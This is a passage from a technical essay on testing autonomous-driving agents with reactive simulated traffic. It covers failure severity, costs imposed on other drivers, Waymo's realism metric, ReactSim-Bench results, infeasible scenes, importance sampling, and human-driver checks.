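Failures also need to be weighted by severity. Some of A's 50 failures with firm drivers may be crashes, and others may be cases where A stopped at the end of the slip road, but a pass rate counts them the same. Reporting crashes, forced emergency braking and failures to merge separately would show whether A is dangerous or merely slow.

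### What the agent costs others

A merge can pass even if another driver has to brake fairly hard, as long as the braking isn't an emergency stop. The suite should therefore record the burden on others alongside each pass, such as the hardest braking the agent caused, the time others lost, or the detour a pedestrian made. In customer service, it can count the turns a customer needed beyond those in the shortest successful conversation on the same task, including repeated answers and corrections.

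Suppose A made the yielding driver brake harder than 4 m/s² in 60 of its 190 successful merges, and B did so in 12 of its 184. If merges that cause such hard braking don't count as passes, A has 130 passes and B has 172, so B leads with yielding traffic as well.

Measuring delay requires a baseline, because a driver in heavy traffic loses time whatever the agent does. Sun and colleagues considered three baselines based on how the other driver would fare if the robot car were absent, if it did everything it could to help him, and if it continued as before. The choice of baseline made no difference when the robot car changed lanes in front of someone who wanted to keep his speed, but it determined who went first in the right-turn case. A benchmark should state which baseline it uses. It could also report how much human drivers delay others in the same scenes, because some delay is unavoidable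 in a dense merge.

Sun and colleagues penalize only the increase in the other driver's cost, because a car penalized for costs it did not cause may become too cautious. Their measure also gives no credit for leaving someone better off than in the baseline. The same rule makes sense in a test suite, because otherwise an agent could offset a dangerous cut-in by being generous elsewhere.

An agent can pass a test and impose little on the other party while still holding up everyone behind it. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, for crashes and for excessive caution, which a count of collisions would miss. They used 14 kinds of encounter and graded the system's behaviour on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. When another car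 cut in, the system never crashed, but it overreacted in 81% of cases. It also never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but in 71% of cases it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had crossed.

### Realistic traffic

All of these measurements depend on how good the counterparts are. The best-known test of simulated traffic is a challenge run by the robotaxi company Waymo. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) argues that replayed cars make people seem much more aggressive than they are, while IDM cars are too accommodating. The challenge rewards traffic that falls between the two.

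An entrant's model receives about a second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. The organisers then measure nine things about each road user. Four concern speed, acceleration and turning. Three concern others on the road: distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision. The last two are its distance to the road edge and whether it leaves the road.

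For each measurement, the 32 simulations produce a histogram, and the organisers look up how probable the recorded values are under it. If h(xₜ) is the probability of the value recorded at step *t*, and there are T valid steps, then

m = exp[ (1/T) Σₜ log h(xₜ) ]

The realism score is a weighted average of the nine *m* values, in which collisions and leaving the road originally counted double. Random movement scored 0.155, constant speed 0.287 and the best 2023 entry 0.645. A model that copied the true recording 32 times scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum. Even a perfect copy scores below 1 because a histogram covers all eight seconds, so the copy's probability is spread over the different speeds the car had during that time.

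This design lets a simulated car leave the recorded path as long as it moves in similar ways, and it scores a model that produces varied futures higher than one that repeats its best guess. But pooling the time steps discards the order of events. Suppose a recorded driver travels at 15 m/s, slows to 10 when someone merges and then speeds up again. A simulated driver who slows down in the same way three seconds before the merge produces the same speed histogram, although nothing has happened yet to make him slow down.

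In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examined a later version in which collisions and leaving the road make up half the score. On scenes without labelling errors, a perfect copy of the recordings scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 simulations lowered this to 0.57. Adding 32 collisions to a single simulation had almost no effect, because the score depends only on whether each simulation contains a collision, not how many.

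She also found that 4.2% of recorded paths in a sample appear to contain a collision and 16.3% appear to leave the road, nearly always because of labelling errors. A model that copied every movement but never collided or left the road scored only 0.72, near the bottom of the leaderboard. The comparison is loose because the entrants faced different scenes, but it shows that a model can gain points by reproducing errors in the data.

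Two kinds of traffic can also have similar realism scores but very different effects on an agent. In BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, the aggressive and cautious cars both have a realism score of 0.68, and IDM cars have 0.67. Yet PDM-Closed scores more than twice as high among the aggressive cars as among the cautious ones. A simulator with a good realism score may therefore still give an agent the wrong result.

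Most importantly for testing, the entrant also controls the automated vehicle. Separate models may move that vehicle and the others, but the entrant supplies both, so no one else's software does anything unexpected in the scene. Montali and colleagues suggest adding an automated vehicle that entrants don't control.

### ReactSim-Bench

*ReactSim-Bench* (June 2026) gives the automated vehicle a new path and checks how the simulated traffic responds. To generate these paths, it selects nuPlan scenes with other vehicles nearby and runs a learned planner 16 times in each. It withholds the planner's route and increases the randomness of its output, which is meant to make the planner turn, change lanes or stop where the recorded car did not.

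Automatic filters removed paths that were too similar to the recording, left the road, were physically impossible, involved too little interaction, or ran into stationary or slow vehicles. People then checked the rest and kept at most one path per scene. This left 2,636 scenes. The vehicle mainly changes its speed in 937 of them, its position across the road in 900, and its direction in 799. When the other cars replay their recordings, at least one of them collides with the vehicle in 83% of scenes.

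During a test, the automated vehicle follows its new path regardless of what happens. The traffic model receives only the vehicle's past positions and has to respond as the test runs. This reverses the usual roles, since the traffic is under test and the automated vehicle is the replayed counterpart.

The main measure is the number of simulated vehicles at fault in a collision with the automated vehicle. A simulated vehicle is not at fault if it is standing still or if the automated vehicle hits it from behind. A stricter count includes every vehicle that comes within half a second of a collision. The benchmark also checks for collisions among simulated road users, leaving the road, driving against traffic, and impossible acceleration or steering.

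The table compares these results with a second test, in which the traffic model also controls the automated vehicle, as in Waymo's challenge. Path error is the average distance from the recorded positions. The other figures are counts per 100 scenes.

| Traffic model | Path error, model controls all | Collisions, model controls all | Collisions, altered vehicle | Near or actual collisions, altered vehicle |
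|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | – | – | 98.3 | 153.8 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 25.3 | 62.0 | 94.8 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 7.8 | 14.6 | 58.2 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 8.2 | 22.8 | 47.1 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 1.3 | 14.2 | 39.8 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 1.0 | 14.3 | 40.3 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 1.0 | 14.1 | 41.7 |

CATK is SMART with further training, in which the model drives from its own earlier outputs and learns to return to the recorded path. This made it slightly more realistic. Its path error fell from 0.802 to 0.799 m, its movements matched the recordings better, and it had fewer collisions when it controlled everyone. But its results with the altered vehicle were slightly worse than SMART's.

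Over all 2,636 scenes, CATK caused only about two more collisions than SMART and had 14 more near or actual collisions, and *ReactSim-Bench* gives no confidence intervals. The safer conclusion is that the gain in realism brought no improvement in response. One would expect this from the training, which corrects the model whenever it leaves the recorded path, because the recordings do not show what the same drivers would have done if the automated vehicle had merged two seconds earlier. In one such merge, CATK's car slowed down but still hit the vehicle, while TrajTok's car braked in time.

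A model that controls every vehicle also has an advantage it will lose in real use. When it predicts that the automated vehicle will wait, the vehicle waits, because the model moves it. This advantage probably accounts for part of the increase from about 1 to 14 collisions per 100 scenes, although the altered scenes are also harder.

Tuning for realism can make traffic slower to react. With the altered vehicle, models generally did better when they updated their plans more than once a second, because they took its movements into account sooner. *ReactSim-Bench* cites earlier work in which less frequent updates improved realism on Waymo's challenge, where nothing unexpected happens between updates and each update adds a little error.

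The benchmark detects traffic that yields too little, but not traffic that yields too much. A simulated driver who stops whenever the automated vehicle comes near would have almost no at-fault collisions, and none of the measures penalizes needless stopping. The automated vehicle also follows a fixed path, so the benchmark cannot test exchanges in which each side adjusts to the other.

### Further checks on a counterpart

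A tester can check for excessive yielding by plotting how often the simulated driver gives way at each gap size and comparing the curve with human data. The Leeds encounters between drivers and pedestrians provide such curves for crossings. Running the same scenario with and without the agent's manoeuvre shows when the driver's behaviour starts to change. If it changes before the driver could have seen anything, the model is using information a person would not have. If it never changes, the simulated driver is in practice no different from a replayed one.

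A test suite also needs to count collisions with the agent separately from collisions among the other cars. In *nuPlan-R*, IDM cars left the road least often and had the fewest collisions among themselves, but they hit the agent's car more often than the learned traffic did because they reacted late in complex scenes. An overall collision rate could have hidden the higher rate of collisions with the agent.

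The style labels given to counterparts also need checking. BehaviorBench put each of its three styles in control of the agent's car among IDM traffic. The aggressive style collided most, as intended, but the cautious style was nearly as uncomfortable to ride in because it kept braking to preserve its gap. A counterpart labeled "cautious" may therefore differ from a normal one in several ways.

### Impossible scenes and hostile drivers

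Some merges may be impossible. If a firm driver is level with the agent and the slip road ends in 10 m, every agent will fail. Such scenes lower all scores, and can also widen the response gap if the agent could have passed with a yielding driver. To exclude them, Liu and colleagues calculate how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a crash in each scene, and compare this with human braking, using 11,701 recorded examples for cut-ins. They call a scene infeasible, and leave it out, if it requires harder braking than any recorded driver managed.

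A reference agent provides a rougher check. In *WorldOcc* (2026), a program that follows the recorded human path scored 0.81 with one adversarial vehicle and 0.63 with up to 16, so part of the other planners' decline comes from the harder traffic itself. But this program does not react, so its failures don't show that a scene is impossible. A planner given the counterpart's actions in advance would be a better reference. If even this planner finds no safe path, the tester should set the scene aside and report the number of such scenes.

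A search for difficult counterparts will find drivers who deliberately swerve into the agent unless the search is constrained. *World Models as Adversaries* allows at most two hostile vehicles at a time. *How corner is a corner case?* (2026) lets the tester set a percentile of severity instead of a fixed physical target. In one motorway scene, raising the percentile from the 10th to the 90th reduced the shortest time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it from 2.74 to 0.30 seconds. A fixed target of half a second would push every scene toward the same severity, even one that began calmly. But once generated, these hostile cars follow fixed paths and do not react to the agent, as in several earlier systems, so testers can wrongly blame the agent, as they can with replay.

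The crash rate in hostile traffic also doesn't directly measure how often an agent will crash on the road. Liu and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. If a dangerous manoeuvre has probability pᵢ in normal traffic and qᵢ in the test, a crash that follows it counts as pᵢ/qᵢ of a crash. A crash after a swerve that happens once in 10,000 encounters on the road and once in ten in the test counts as a thousandth of a crash. By this method, Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as human drivers.

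The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of pᵢ. The team's simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. That supports the model of how people drive around each other, but it may not support the model's predictions of how they would respond to an automated car.

### Repeatability and people

Counterparts behave the same way every time in a replayed test, but their behaviour can vary between runs of a responsive one. Fixing the random numbers makes runs more repeatable, provided each counterpart has its own sequence. If all the cars in a driving test draw from one sequence, an extra draw by one car changes the behaviour of all the others, and two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. Differences that remain when each car has its own sequence are part of what the test is supposed to measure.

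An agent's behavior can also vary between runs, so Liu and colleagues ran each scene three times and counted it as failed if any run ended in a collision. Under this rule, an agent with a 10% chance of crashing in each run would fail a scene 27% of the time. That strictness is suitable for safety testing, but readers need to know the number of runs to interpret the result.

Adaptive counterparts cause a different problem. Each agent faces opponents fitted to its own weaknesses, so scores are hard to compare between agents. The tester can make the test repeatable by saving every counterpart that caused a failure and using it on later versions of the agent. Each new version also needs a new search, because the Go programs that resisted old attackers lost to new ones. Updating the reactive traffic also breaks the comparison with earlier scores, unless the old traffic stays in the suite for a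 while.

People are the most important check, although they are the least repeatable counterparts. The tester could have people drive 60 of the 200 merges in linked driving simulators, with 30 chosen at random and 30 from the 48 in which A's outcome depended on the driver. The random 30 estimate how A would do overall, and the other 30 show which simulated driver people resemble. The same people should also meet agent B, in random order and without knowing which agent is which, because the agents' ranking matters more than their exact scores.

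Recruiting 60 people for one merge each is better than recruiting 12 for five each. When each person takes part in *m* encounters and a share ρ of the variation lies between people, the effective sample size is the total number of encounters divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. In Leeds, about 43% of the unexplained variation lay between pairs. If that applied here, 60 merges by 12 people would be equivalent to about 22 independent ones. As with simulated customers, if people and the reactive counterpart rank the agents differently, the counterpart needs improvement before anyone uses it to choose between agents.

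### Questions replay still answers

Not every test needs this. Replay is enough to check whether the software detects the people in a recording, stays on the road, stops at red lights and produces each plan in time. It can also eliminate the worst of a hundred candidates before the more resource-intensive runs begin. It is also suitable when the other party would not have responded anyway or has priority over the agent.

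Recordings also contain events that few people would think to script, such as a ladder falling off a van. Replay can reproduce the seconds before such an event exactly. To find out how long the recording stays valid, the tester can run a reactive model alongside it and note when the modeled driver would first have braked or steered differently from the recorded one. The reactive model can take over from that moment, so the test keeps the falling ladder and the drivers behind can still avoid the agent.
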